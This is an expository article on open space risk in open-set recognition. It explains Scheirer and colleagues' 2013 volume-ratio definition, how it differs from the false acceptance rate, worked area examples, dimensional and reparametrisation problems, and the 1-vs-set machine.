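# Open space risk in open-set recognition: how it is defined, why it is hard to measure, and what is measured instead

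## What an open-set classifier must do, and which error is in question

In open-set recognition, a machine-learning classifier receives some inputs from classes that were missing from its training data. An open-set classifier must name the class of any input that belongs to a training class and reject everything else as unknown. Ordinary, or closed-set, classification omits rejection because it assumes that every input belongs to a training class. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the open-set task its first formal definition and introduced open space risk, a penalty for giving known labels to regions far from any training example. One of the paper's motivating examples is a program for biologists that looks for a single species of fish. Pictures of that species are easy enough to gather, but nobody can gather pictures of everything else that might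 appear.

In a smaller example, a classifier is trained on images of the handwritten digits 0 to 5, then tested on all ten digits. Researchers often run this test, usually on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 digit images. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) treats the split into six known and four unknown digits as part of an established protocol and reports results over five random choices of the six known digits.

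A program first turns each image into a feature vector, a list of *d* numbers, which makes the image a point in a *d*-dimensional feature space. The numbers may be raw pixel brightnesses (784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels) or the output of a late layer in a neural network. The classifier then computes a class score for each of the six digits from the feature vector. Neural networks usually pass their raw scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the six results are positive and add up to one. The largest of the six is the network's confidence. The simplest way to add a reject option is to set a threshold for the top score. The classifier rejects the image if the top score falls below the threshold, and otherwise accepts it and returns the top-scoring digit.

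The digits 0 to 5 are the known classes. The digits 6 to 9 are unknown classes, and so are Devanagari characters, smudges and anything else that never appeared in training. A designer may also train on some letters purely as examples of what to reject, which makes letters a negative class. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) calls such classes "background" or "known unknown" classes and points out that they cannot cover everything the classifier must reject, because there are infinitely many classes to reject and training can use only a small subset of them.

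### Five outcomes and two measures

For a known input the classifier can do three things, and for an unknown input two.

| Input | Classifier's response | Outcome | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 (known) | Labels it 4 | Correct classification | Adds no loss to empirical risk |
| A 4 (known) | Labels it 1 | Misclassification | Raises empirical risk |
| A 4 (known) | Rejects it | False rejection | Raises empirical risk, at a cost the designer chooses |
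| A 9 (unknown) | Rejects it | Correct rejection | Lowers the false acceptance rate |
| A 9 (unknown) | Labels it 4 | False acceptance | Raises the false acceptance rate |

Empirical risk is the average loss over the labelled training data. For *N* training examples with feature vectors $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, a classifier $f$ and a loss $L$, it is

$$R_E(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f(x_i), y_i).$$

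In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the training set includes negative classes, accepting one of their examples also counts as a wrong answer. The designer has everything in the formula before the classifier goes into use.

The false acceptance rate (FAR), which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of unknown-class inputs that receive a known label. The FAR depends on which unknown inputs the classifier receives. Suppose the digit classifier accepts 40% of nines, because they resemble fours, and 5% each of sixes, sevens and eights. If these four digits arrive equally often, its FAR is just under 14%. If only nines arrive, its FAR is 40%. Raising the threshold lowers the FAR but also rejects more digits from the known classes. Researchers summarise this trade-off with measures such as AUROC and OSCR.

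How much harm a false acceptance does depends on the use. A face watch-list compares passers-by with a short list of wanted people, and almost nobody who passes is on it. With 10,000 passers-by a day, a false accept rate of 1% means a hundred false alerts. That is why Scheirer and colleagues let the designer set a maximum false accept rate as a hard constraint, although this constraint can limit only errors in the training set. In intrusion detection, the unknown class is a new kind of attack, and accepting it means labelling it as a familiar attack or as normal traffic. *MMF* (2020) applies the design of the digit experiments to the related problem of malware classification, with six of nine malware families as the known classes. For medical images, Yang, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) for a very conservative classifier that predicts only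 on samples from the training distribution.

### Why an ordinary classifier labels points far from its data

A classifier without a threshold accepts every input, because it always returns the class with the highest score. It therefore divides the whole feature space, out to infinity, among the known classes. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine (SVM), which in its linear form separates two classes with a flat boundary. Everything on one side might be labelled "dog", including regions that contain no training images. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the unknown*, call this the over-occupied space problem. Minimising empirical risk does not discourage it, because labelling a region without training data adds no loss.

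A threshold would repair the fault if scores fell with distance from the training data. In a large family of neural networks they do the opposite, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved. The family is that of ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network cuts the feature space into finitely many convex pieces, and on each piece every raw class score is a linear function plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and move outward along the line $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ growing. A straight line cannot leave a convex piece and come back to it, and the pieces are finite in number, so beyond some distance the line stays in one piece for good. There the raw score of class $k$ is

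$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for the piece. Unless two classes tie for the lead, the leading class draws ahead of the others by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns a growing margin into a confidence approaching 1. For six digits, with the five losers level, a lead of 2.5 gives a confidence of 71%, a lead of 5 gives 97% and a lead of 10 gives 99.98%. The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical coefficients $v_k$ on a piece. Rescaling the scores before the softmax does not help, and neither does a threshold on the confidence.

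The theorem requires unbounded inputs, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, though their experiment suggests that the bounds give limited protection against overconfidence. They scaled up random noise images until a network trained on MNIST reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of only 1.5. After they clipped the pixels to the valid range, the network still gave 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

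Other designs avoid high confidence in the known classes far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples, and Hein and colleagues show that its confidence is nearly equal across classes far from all the examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class, whose score dominates at great distance, also prevents this overconfidence.

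Unknown inputs can also receive high confidence without being far from the training data. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on the ten MNIST digits and showed it Devanagari characters, most of which received a high score for some digit. A threshold strict enough to reject them would have rejected most of the digits as well. Adding letters as a negative class moved most of the Devanagari characters into the region for rejection, but many still overlapped with the digits.

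### Ambiguous inputs and unknown inputs

Reject options are much older than open-set recognition, and the classical one serves a different purpose. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of damaged or noisy characters as a decision problem and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Let a correct answer have a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of $\lambda$. If the most probable class has probability $p$ given the input, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so rejecting is better whenever $p < 1-\lambda$. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives Chow's rule in this form. When $\lambda = 0.1$, the classifier answers only if $p$ is at least 0.9. In 1970, Chow gave a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

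The probabilities in the rule cover only the known classes and add up to one. If the known classes are the digits 0 to 5, a scrawl halfway between a 3 and a 5 splits the probability between those two, and the rule correctly rejects it. But a neat 9 may resemble only the 4, in which case 4 gets nearly all the probability and the rule accepts the 9 as a 4. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, therefore place classification with a reject option under the closed-set assumption and warn against confusing it with open-set recognition.

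*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises where classes overlap or where the chosen family of models cannot express the true boundary, and more training data fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection applies to inputs too dissimilar from the training examples, whether because of a broken sensor, a deliberate attack, drift over time or a situation missing from the training set. Novelty rejection is closer to the open-set task but not identical to it. An oddly written 3 can be far from every training example and still be a 3, and if the classifier was never trained on 9s, a 9 can still be close to its training examples of 4.

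Open-set recognition overlaps with novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection. As Yang and colleagues define it, novelty detection only determines whether an input falls outside all the training categories, while open-set recognition must also classify the inputs that do not. They consider out-of-distribution detection, for an ordinary classification problem, to be the same task as open-set recognition but tested differently. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, as with the ten digits, whereas out-of-distribution researchers train on one dataset and draw the unknown inputs from others. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) also identifies the benchmark setup as the main difference. Yang and colleagues add that extra training data from outside the known classes is discouraged in open-set recognition. This is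 more a custom than a rule, since Scheirer's own definition allows negative classes and Dhamija and colleagues train on letters.

### A volume ratio and an error rate

Open space risk and the FAR both concern known labels in the wrong place, and they are different quantities. Open space risk is a ratio of volumes: of all the feature space that the classifier labels as known, the share that lies far from the training data. The FAR is a probability. Write $a(x)=1$ where the classifier accepts and $a(x)=0$ where it rejects, and let $p_U$ be the probability density of the unknown inputs that will arrive in use. Then

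$$\mathrm{FAR}(f) = \int a(x)\,p_U(x)\,dx.$$

The volume ratio does not include $p_U$, so a designer can in principle compute it before any unknown input has appeared, but cannot tell from the ratio alone how many unknown inputs the classifier will accept.

In a feature space of 100 square units, the training data might cover 10, and a classifier might label as known those 10 and another 10 in open space. Its open space risk would be 10/20, or 50%. Its FAR would be zero if every unknown input landed in the 80 units it rejects, and 100% if they all landed in the 20 it accepts. If unknown inputs were spread evenly over open space, the FAR would be 10/90, or about 11%, because its denominator is all of open space, while the denominator of open space risk is the accepted region. Unknown nines that fall among the known fours are false acceptances close to the training data, so a classifier could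 accept every one of them and still have an open space risk of zero.

A classifier's false acceptance rate (FAR) can vary widely with the unknown inputs used to test it. Hein and colleagues trained a network in the standard way on all ten MNIST digits and set the threshold so that it accepted 95% of test digits. It then accepted 37% of handwritten letters, 12% of pictures of clothing, 0.3% of greyscale photographs and almost no noise images. When they altered the noise to raise the network's confidence, it accepted all of the noise images. Among the unaltered inputs, the network accepted letters most often, even though letters occupy a vanishingly small part of pixel space and nearly all of that space consists of images that look like noise.

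The literature sometimes conflates the chance of accepting an unknown input with the volume ratio. Geng and colleagues introduce open space risk as the risk of labelling a sample in open space as a known class, which sounds like a chance of error. They concede that it is hard to analyse quantitatively without access to the unknown classes, and then give the volume ratio. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues likewise move from the risk of labelling distant instances to the ratio. A claim that a method "reduces open space risk" may therefore mean that the accepted volume shrank or that fewer unknown inputs were accepted, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Scheirer and colleagues more cautiously offered the ratio as one theoretical possibility among several, and noted that it includes no loss function, class densities or class priors.

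## Computing open space risk from Scheirer's definition

### From the ideal risk to a ratio of volumes

The 2013 paper starts from the error that a designer would most like to minimise. Scheirer and colleagues assume a joint probability distribution $P(x,y)$, which describes how often each feature vector $x$ turns up with each label $y$. For simplicity they consider one class of interest, say the digit 4, against everything else. A loss $L(x,y,f(x))$ is zero when the recognition function $f$ gives the right label, and can be positive when it does not. The ideal risk is the expected loss over everything that can arrive:

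$$R_I(f)=\int_{\mathbb{R}^d\times\mathbb{N}} L(x,y,f(x))\,dP(x,y).$$

Nobody can evaluate this integral because $P$ is unknown. The usual approach is to replace $P$ with the training examples, weighted equally, which turns the ideal risk into the empirical risk. The problem is still ill-posed in general, so learning methods add an assumption, often that $f$ is smooth. Scheirer and colleagues add knowledge of where the training examples lie, because a designer has no good basis for assigning the label 4 far from all of them.

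The ideal definition of open space, everything outside the region where 4 is the most probable label, would be circular because finding that region is the classifier's task. The paper instead uses distance from the data, and needs a rule for how much risk to assign to distant points. It uses the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes formulated in 1921. Under this principle, if we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives, each has the same probability relative to what we know. The paper therefore treats every label, known or unknown, as equally likely at every point of open space.

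A constant density over an infinite space cannot integrate to one, as Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge, so they work inside a large ball and make probability proportional to volume. The labels raise the same problem, because they are numbered with the natural numbers. As Shackel points out in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, a countably infinite set has no equal probabilities that add up to one. This second problem does not appear in Scheirer and colleagues' formula, because they started with indifference between labels but ended up with a formula that contains no label probabilities and assumes indifference between places instead.

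The formula is

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. $S_o$ is a large ball that contains all the positive training examples, and $O$ is the open space inside it. Integrating $f$ therefore gives the volume (Lebesgue measure) of the region where it is 1. The numerator is the volume of accepted open space, and the denominator is the volume of everything accepted within the ball. If inputs were spread evenly over $S_o$, the ratio would be the share of accepted inputs that lie in open space.

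Code for the formula should use the classifier's 0-or-1 decision, not its raw score. Later in the same paper, $f(x)>0$ means recognition, and Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, likewise let $f$ take any real value without changing the integrals. With raw scores, doubling the scores in open space would change the ratio without changing any decision, and negative scores would subtract from the volume.

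The original paper leaves $O$ as "the space far from known data". Bendale and Boult make this exact:

$$O = S_o - \bigcup_{i} B_r(x_i),$$

where $B_r(x_i)$ is a ball of radius $r$ around training example $x_i$. A point is in open space if it is farther than $r$ from every such example. They subtract balls around the positive training examples, whereas Geng and colleagues also count the data of negative classes as known, so the space around a training letter may or may not be open, depending on the source. For several known classes, Feng, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, take the union of the open regions that the classifier gives to any known class and divide it by the whole region with known labels.

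Scheirer and colleagues offer the ratio as only one possible definition. They say that adding a loss function, class densities and class priors might make it more precise, but they leave these out because the priors and distributions of the unknown classes are unknown, so a designer would have to assume them. Geng and colleagues call the formula a "qualitative description" of the risk.

### The open set risk objective

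A classifier that accepts nothing accepts no open space, so open space risk needs a counterweight. The paper defines open-set recognition as the search for the function that minimises the open set risk:

$$\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\left\{R_O(f)+\lambda_r R_E\big(f(\hat V\cup\hat K)\big)\right\}.$$

$\hat V$ holds the $m$ positive training examples and $\hat K$ holds $n$ training examples from other known classes. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions the designer allows, and $R_E$ is the empirical risk. The constant $\lambda_r$ multiplies the empirical risk, so a larger value gives more weight to the training data and less to open space. Scheirer and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments. They prefer the inverse of the F-measure for $R_E$. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that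 the classifier accepts).

A designer can add limits on the training errors:

$$\alpha m \ge \sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(f(v_i)),\qquad \beta n \ge \sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(f(k_j)).$$

The first limits errors on positive examples $v_i$, and the second limits errors on negative examples $k_j$. The designer chooses the loss $\phi$. If $\phi$ counts errors, then with $n=200$ and $\beta=0.05$ the classifier may accept at most ten of the negative examples. With a loss such as the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$, the sign of the score has to be reversed for negative examples, because they should score low. Limits that are too strict may leave no solution, and the paper suggests fixing one limit and optimising the other.

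The choice of $\mathcal{H}$ matters because, if any function is allowed, a classifier that rejects nearly every new 4 can minimise open set risk. One such classifier accepts only a tiny ball around each positive training example. If no negative example falls into a ball, it makes no training errors, and because every ball lies within $r$ of an example, it accepts no open space. Bendale and Boult similarly warn that a threshold strict enough for zero open space risk may leave little or no generalisation.

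### Three accepted regions in the plane

A small example with exact areas shows how the ratio behaves. Let the feature space be a plane, let the training data of one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and let $r$ be so small that "near" means inside this disc. $S_o$ is a disc of radius 10 with the same centre. Three classifiers accept different regions:

- the half-plane $x>0$, as a linear classifier would;
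- the slab between $x=0.2$ and $x=0.7$;
- a disc of radius 1.2 around the origin.

The half-plane covers half of $S_o$, or $50\pi\approx157.1$ square units, of which $\pi/2\approx1.6$ are near the data. For the slab, the area inside a circle of radius $R$ is

$$2\int_{0.2}^{0.7}\sqrt{R^2-x^2}\,dx=\Big[x\sqrt{R^2-x^2}+R^2\arcsin(x/R)\Big]_{0.2}^{0.7},$$

which gives 9.99 for $R=10$ and 0.88 for $R=1$. The slab therefore accepts 9.11 square units of open space. The disc accepts $1.44\pi\approx4.52$ square units, of which $0.44\pi\approx1.38$ are open.

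The 2013 formula divides these open areas by all accepted area. In their prose, though, Scheirer and colleagues compare open space with "the full space", and several later papers use similar wording next to the unchanged formula. Geng and colleagues use "overall measure space", Barcina-Blanco and colleagues use total measure space, and *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) uses "the whole space". Taken literally, these phrases mean the area of the entire ball, accepted or not. A third option is to divide by the accepted area near the data. The table gives the results of all three for balls of radius 10 and 20.

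| Accepted region | Radius of $S_o$ | Accepted open area | Divided by all accepted area (2013 formula) | Divided by the whole ball | Divided by accepted area near the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | 10 | 155.5 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 99 |
| Half-plane | 20 | 626.7 | 0.998 | 0.499 | 399 |
| Slab | 10 | 9.11 | 0.912 | 0.029 | 10.4 |
| Slab | 20 | 19.12 | 0.956 | 0.015 | 21.8 |
| Disc | 10 | 1.38 | 0.306 | 0.0044 | 0.44 |
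| Disc | 20 | 1.38 | 0.306 | 0.0011 | 0.44 |

All three denominators rank the classifiers in the same order here, but the gaps between them differ greatly. The slab's risk is almost as high as the half-plane's under the 2013 formula, but only about a seventeenth of it when measured against the whole ball. If the 2013 ratio is $p$, the third ratio is $p/(1-p)$, so the two always rank classifiers the same way. The third ratio has no upper limit, however, so it shouldn't be read as a percentage.

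The choice of denominator can change which classifier has the lower open set risk. Suppose the training examples are spread evenly over their disc, and let the empirical risk be the share of them that the classifier rejects. The half-plane rejects 50% and the slab 72%. With $\lambda_r=1$, the open set risk under the 2013 formula is 1.49 for the half-plane and 1.63 for the slab, so the half-plane is better. With the whole ball as denominator, the risks are 0.99 and 0.75, so the slab is better.

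The 2013 ratio can also fall while the accepted part of open space stays the same. If the slab classifier is changed to also accept the whole training disc, it still accepts 9.11 square units of open space, but its ratio drops from 0.91 to 0.74 because the denominator grows. It still falsely accepts as many unknown inputs in open space as before. A report that open space risk fell should therefore give the numerator as well as the ratio.

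When the radius of $S_o$ doubles, the disc's 2013 ratio does not change, because the disc lies well inside both balls, but its share of the whole ball falls to a quarter of what it was. The half-plane and the slab extend to the edge of any ball, and their 2013 ratios climb towards 1 as the ball grows. The same happens with many neural networks. By Hein and colleagues' theorem, a ReLU network with a fixed confidence threshold accepts nearly all of a large enough ball. Its 2013 ratio therefore tends to 1 however well or badly it handles the unknown inputs that actually arrive, so the ratio is useless for comparing two such networks.

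### Does a slab have zero risk?

The original paper gives the slab a risk of zero, but the table lists 0.91. That claim matters because the slab is the accepted region of the paper's own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine.

It rests on a simplified version of the ratio, the shell-modelled risk. Let $S_y$ be a ball of radius $r_y$ that contains the training data, and let $S_o$ be a much larger ball of radius $r_o$ with the same centre. Everything in the shell between the two counts as open space. For a linear classifier that accepts a half-space $h$ through the centre, the paper's equation 11 gives

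$$R_{Sh}(f)=1-\frac{\int_{S_y\cap h}dx}{\int_{S_o\cap h}dx}\approx1-\frac{r_y^d}{r_o^d}\approx1.$$

With $r_y=1$, $r_o=10$ and $d=2$, this is $1-1/100=0.99$, as in the table. Scheirer and colleagues then consider a slab of fixed thickness that does not contain the centre. They cite a result that the ratio of the slab's volume to the ball's volume goes to zero as the radius grows, and conclude that the slab's shell-modelled risk is zero.

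The cited result is correct, but it compares the slab with the whole ball. Equation 11 has the accepted volume in its denominator. For a slab $g$, the same equation gives

$$R_{Sh}(f)=1-\frac{\int_{S_y\cap g}dx}{\int_{S_o\cap g}dx}.$$

The numerator of the fraction stays fixed as $S_o$ grows. The denominator grows roughly as $r_o^{d-1}$, because the slab is thin in one direction and extends to the edge of the ball in all the others. In two or more dimensions, the fraction therefore tends to 0 and the risk tends to 1. For the slab in the plane, the risk is 0.91 at radius 10, 0.96 at radius 20 and 0.99 at radius 100. On a line, the risk stays bounded away from 1 because the slab is an interval of fixed length.

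If the denominator is the volume of the whole ball, the slab's risk approaches 0, but the half-space's approaches one half. If it is the accepted volume, both approach 1. The paper mixes the two denominators when it contrasts a half-space with risk near 1 and a slab with risk 0. Its claim that risk is directly proportional to the slab's thickness, for a large ball of fixed size, also requires dividing by the volume of the whole ball. In the plane example, halving the slab's thickness, so that it runs from 0.2 to 0.45, cuts its share of the ball from 0.029 to 0.014. The 2013 ratio falls only from 0.912 to 0.906, because the accepted area near the data shrinks too.

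Fei and Liu (2016), in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, call the slab's open space risk "still infinite", meaning that the accepted area has no bound in an infinite plane. The three results are geometrically compatible, because a slab has infinite area, takes up a vanishing share of a growing ball, and consists almost entirely of open space. The practical results of the 1-vs-set machine do not depend on the risk being zero, since training penalises the distance between the slab's two planes and never computes the ratio.

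### What counts as near the data

The worked example made $r$ negligible. If everything within 0.2 of a training example counts as near instead, the near region is a disc of radius 1.2. The third classifier accepts exactly this disc, so its risk falls from 0.31 to zero. At $r=0.1$, its risk would be 0.16. The slab's risk falls only from 0.91 to 0.89, because most of its area is far from the data. The radius therefore matters most for classifiers that already fit the data closely, which are the ones a designer is likely to be choosing between.

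Real training sets consist of separate points and do not fill a disc. With 100 examples inside the unit disc and $r=0.05$, the balls around them cover at most a quarter of the disc, and the definition counts the rest as open space. A classifier that accepts exactly the unit disc would then have a risk of at least 0.75, all of it from gaps between training examples. A larger $r$ closes the gaps but also pushes the border of open space outwards, and neither the 2013 paper nor the ball formula explains how to choose $r$. Fei and Liu also complain that the definition does not suggest how to specify $O$.

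The definition leaves the choice of near region open. In their own solution, Scheirer et al. choose a ball around the centre of the class, with a radius learned from the data, and have the classifier accept that same ball. Everything the classifier accepts is then near by definition, so the ratio is zero however large the ball is. A bounded ball is still a real improvement on a half-space, but the zero ratio doesn't show whether the ball is a sensible size.

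Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, argue that ball-shaped regions suit only a few shallow models, and redefine open space for neural networks using the output score instead of distance in feature space. A point in the accepted region belongs to open space if its score is more than a margin below the lowest score of any positive training example. Their denominator is the whole region where the score exceeds the threshold.

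For example, a classifier in the plane might have a score that rises with $x$ and accept everything to the right of $x=-1.2$. The leftmost point of the training disc is at $x=-1$. With no margin, Jang and Kim's open space is the strip between $-1.2$ and $-1$, about 2% of the accepted area in the ball of radius 10. Measured by distance, 98% of the accepted area is open. A point at $x=9$ is far from all the data, but Jang and Kim's definition does not count it as open because it scores higher than any training example. The networks that Hein and colleagues describe behave like this far from the data, so a definition by score can leave out the region that the 2013 formula was meant to penalise.

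Feng and colleagues run into a similar problem with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A forest provides a measure of similarity based on how often two inputs end in the same leaf of a tree. But all the points in an unbounded region can have the same similarity to the training data, however far out they are. Feng and colleagues therefore use the similarities to learn a distance and apply their rejection rule to that distance.

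### What happens in many dimensions

The disc of radius 1.2 generalises to a ball of radius 1.2 around training data that fill a ball of radius 1. In $d$ dimensions its 2013 ratio is

$$R_O=1-\frac{1}{1.2^{d}},$$

which is 0.31 in the plane, 0.84 in ten dimensions and 0.99999999 in a hundred. The margin around the data is 20% throughout. Divided by the whole ball of radius 10, the same accepted region goes the other way, from 0.0044 in the plane to about $5\times10^{-10}$ in ten dimensions. So in high dimensions the first denominator makes almost any margin look reckless and the second makes it look perfectly safe.

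Scheirer and colleagues tested on image descriptors with 3,780 numbers. In that space, the accepted ball could extend only about 0.01% beyond the data before the ratio exceeded 0.31. The gaps between training examples would also count as open space, and in high dimensions they make up nearly all the volume inside the data's outline. In the 784 dimensions of MNIST's raw pixels, for example, 70,000 balls of radius 0.9 together cover less than $10^{-30}$ of a ball of radius 1.

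The ratio is also harder to compute in higher dimensions. In the plane, a program can draw random points uniformly from $S_o$, keep those that the classifier accepts, and count how many of them lie farther than $r$ from every training example. With 10,000 draws, about 144 points fall in the disc of radius 1.2 and about 44 of those are open, so the estimate is typically off by 0.04. In ten dimensions, only about one draw in 1.6 billion would fall in the corresponding ball. A program can avoid this problem by drawing points directly from the accepted region if that region has a simple shape, but a neural network's accepted region seldom does. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that computing $R_O$ for a given classifier may be intractable, and they design their method to reduce the risk without calculating it.

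### The same decisions in a different feature space

An invertible linear transformation multiplies every volume by the same factor, so the ratio does not change if open space and the ball are transformed along with the points. Bendale and Boult use this in a theorem about transformed feature spaces, and Feng and colleagues cite the theorem to justify working with features that they have rescaled individually.

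Dropping dimensions is more dangerous because it can hide risk. Projecting the plane onto its horizontal axis turns the training disc into the interval from $-1$ to $1$ and the slab into the interval from 0.2 to 0.7, which lies inside it. Recomputing open space from the projected data then gives the slab a risk of 0, although its risk in the plane is 0.91. Bendale and Boult's theorem avoids this by defining open space after the projection as the image of the original open space. In this example, that image is the whole interval from $-10$ to $10$, because there is open space above and below the disc, so the slab's risk is 1. Bendale and Boult also warn that a small but non-zero risk after projection may correspond to a risk in the original space that grows exponentially with the number of missing dimensions.

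Nonlinear transformations change the ratio even when no dimension is lost. Keep every point of the plane in its direction from the origin, but replace its distance $\rho$ by $\rho^3$. The training disc still has radius 1. The accepted disc had radius 1.2 and now has radius 1.728, so its 2013 ratio rises from 0.31 to $1-1/1.728^2\approx0.67$. Replacing $\rho$ by $\sqrt{\rho}$ lowers it to 0.17. In general, the power $\rho^k$ gives

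$$R_O=1-1.2^{-2k},$$

and by choosing $k$ one can reach any value between 0 and 1. Each map is reversible, so the classifier still accepts and rejects exactly the same images. Its FAR is identical in every version.

This is an old difficulty with the principle of indifference. In 1888 Joseph Bertrand asked about a random chord of a circle. The question is now usually how likely the chord is to be longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is one third if the chords are spread evenly by angle from one corner of the triangle, one half if they are spread evenly by distance along a radius, and one quarter if their midpoints are spread evenly over the circle's area. Shackel shows that on a continuum the principle yields probabilities only after a measure $\mu$ is chosen, as $P(A)=\mu(A)/\mu(X)$ for a part $A$ of the whole $X$. Scheirer and colleagues cite Shackel's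 article when they choose relative Lebesgue measure, though the article concludes that Bertrand's paradox remains unresolved and still refutes the general principle.

Philosophers disagree about that conclusion. *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* argues that the paradox undermines neither the principle of indifference nor the classical interpretation of probability built on it, and that relabelling the same events need not change their probabilities. But it also argues that no way of specifying the principle can guarantee successful predictions. This concession matters more for open space risk than the dispute does, because even if one feature space were the right one in which to assume an even spread, unknown inputs might not be spread evenly in it.

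This problem arises in practice with learned features, because two networks trained on the same digits usually produce different feature spaces. If one has a ratio of 0.2 and the other 0.4, each measured in its own last layer, the gap may come from how the layers stretch space rather than from which inputs the networks accept. A fair comparison must use one space for both networks, with the same $S_o$, $r$ and denominator. Raw pixel space is the obvious choice for images, but its 784 dimensions push the ratio towards 1 for nearly every classifier.

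## Designing a classifier with bounded open space risk

The volume ratio depends on several choices and is hard to compute, so researchers turned to the simpler question of whether the region a classifier accepts is bounded. They can often tell from the classifier's formula, without any sampling. A bounded region also stays bounded under changes of feature space that change the ratio. For example, a disc stays bounded under any continuous, reversible map of the plane onto itself.

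The survey *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) turned this into the criterion that a formal open-set algorithm must have finite open space risk. For the criterion to exclude anything, the accepted volume of open space has to stay finite as the surrounding ball $S_o$ grows without limit. In the plane example, the disc passes, while the half-plane and the slab fail. All three would pass if the criterion were applied literally to the 2013 formula, because that formula defines risk as a share of the accepted volume, which cannot exceed 1.

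### The 1-vs-set machine

A linear SVM accepts a half-space, and its score rises with distance from the boundary plane. The 1-vs-set machine, which Scheirer and colleagues introduced together with the definition of open space risk, adds a second plane parallel to the first. A machine trained to recognize the digit 4 accepts an image only if its score lies between two limits, so it rejects images that score far higher than any 4 in the training set.

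Training starts from an ordinary linear SVM, which may be a binary one or a one-class SVM that learns from positive examples alone. The program scores all the training examples and places the two planes so that they just enclose the positive ones. It then moves each plane inwards or outwards, one training score at a time, to reduce the weighted empirical risk plus a surrogate for open space risk:

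$$\frac{w}{\delta^+}+\frac{\delta^+}{w}+p_A\omega_A+p_\Omega\omega_\Omega.$$

Here $w$ is the slab's width, measured on the score axis from the near plane to the far one, and $\delta^+$ is the gap needed to hold all the positive examples. The last two terms let the user weight the margin spaces $\omega_A$ and $\omega_\Omega$ beside the planes.

If $u$ is the slab's width divided by $\delta^+$, the first two terms sum to $u+1/u$. This sum has a minimum of 2 at $u=1$, where the slab is as wide as the positive data. A slab twice or half as wide scores 2.5, one ten times as wide scores 10.1, and a half-space scores infinity. The surrogate separates slabs from half-spaces far more sharply than the 2013 ratio, which gave 0.91 and 0.99 respectively in the plane. But it measures width in only one direction and does not account for the slab's infinite extent in every other direction.

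The last step adjusts the planes using the weights $p_A$ and $p_\Omega$, which the paper calls pressures. Often no training example lies beyond the far plane, and the program then moves that plane outwards by $p_\Omega\delta^+$, where $p_\Omega$ is 4 by default. If the near plane does not move, the final slab is about five times as wide as the positive data, and $u+1/u$ rises from 2 to 5.2. Scheirer and colleagues chose the defaults to provide extra generalisation, so the classifier they tested does not minimise its own surrogate.

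Scheirer and colleagues tested the classifier using training images and positive test images from Caltech 256 and negative test images from ImageNet. In the experiment with 88 classes, each class in turn was the positive one. The classifier trained on 70 images from that class and 14 from each of five other classes, and was then tested on 30 positive images and 435 negative ones spread over the 87 other classes. In the experiment with 212 classes, it trained on 30 positive images and five from each of six other classes, and was tested on 30 positive images and 6,330 negative ones. The researchers went through all the classes five times, with new random selections each time.

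The researchers compared F-measures because the tests had so many negatives that accuracy would have been a poor measure. A classifier that finds one of 100 positive images and accepts none of 100,000 negative ones is 99.9% accurate, but its F-measure is only 0.02. They used paired t-tests on the same classes, two universes and two kinds of image feature. The one-class and binary 1-vs-set machines were significantly better than other linear machines in all but one case. The binary version also beat SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, in all but one case. When only three negative classes were available for training, it made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than a linear SVM over all the tests, and 10,377 fewer than an RBF SVM.

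The comparison with linear machines is stronger evidence than the comparison with RBF machines, because the linear machines trained on the same images and lacked only the second plane. The RBF machines ran with their software library's default settings, and tuning might have narrowed the gap. The trials also reused the same classes and images, so they were not independent, and the t-tests probably overstate the certainty of the results.

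The machine still fails the 2019 criterion because its slab is unbounded. Scheirer and colleagues called the machine only a first step and named RBF kernels, which can enclose a bounded volume, as the next step.

### Scores under a falling ceiling

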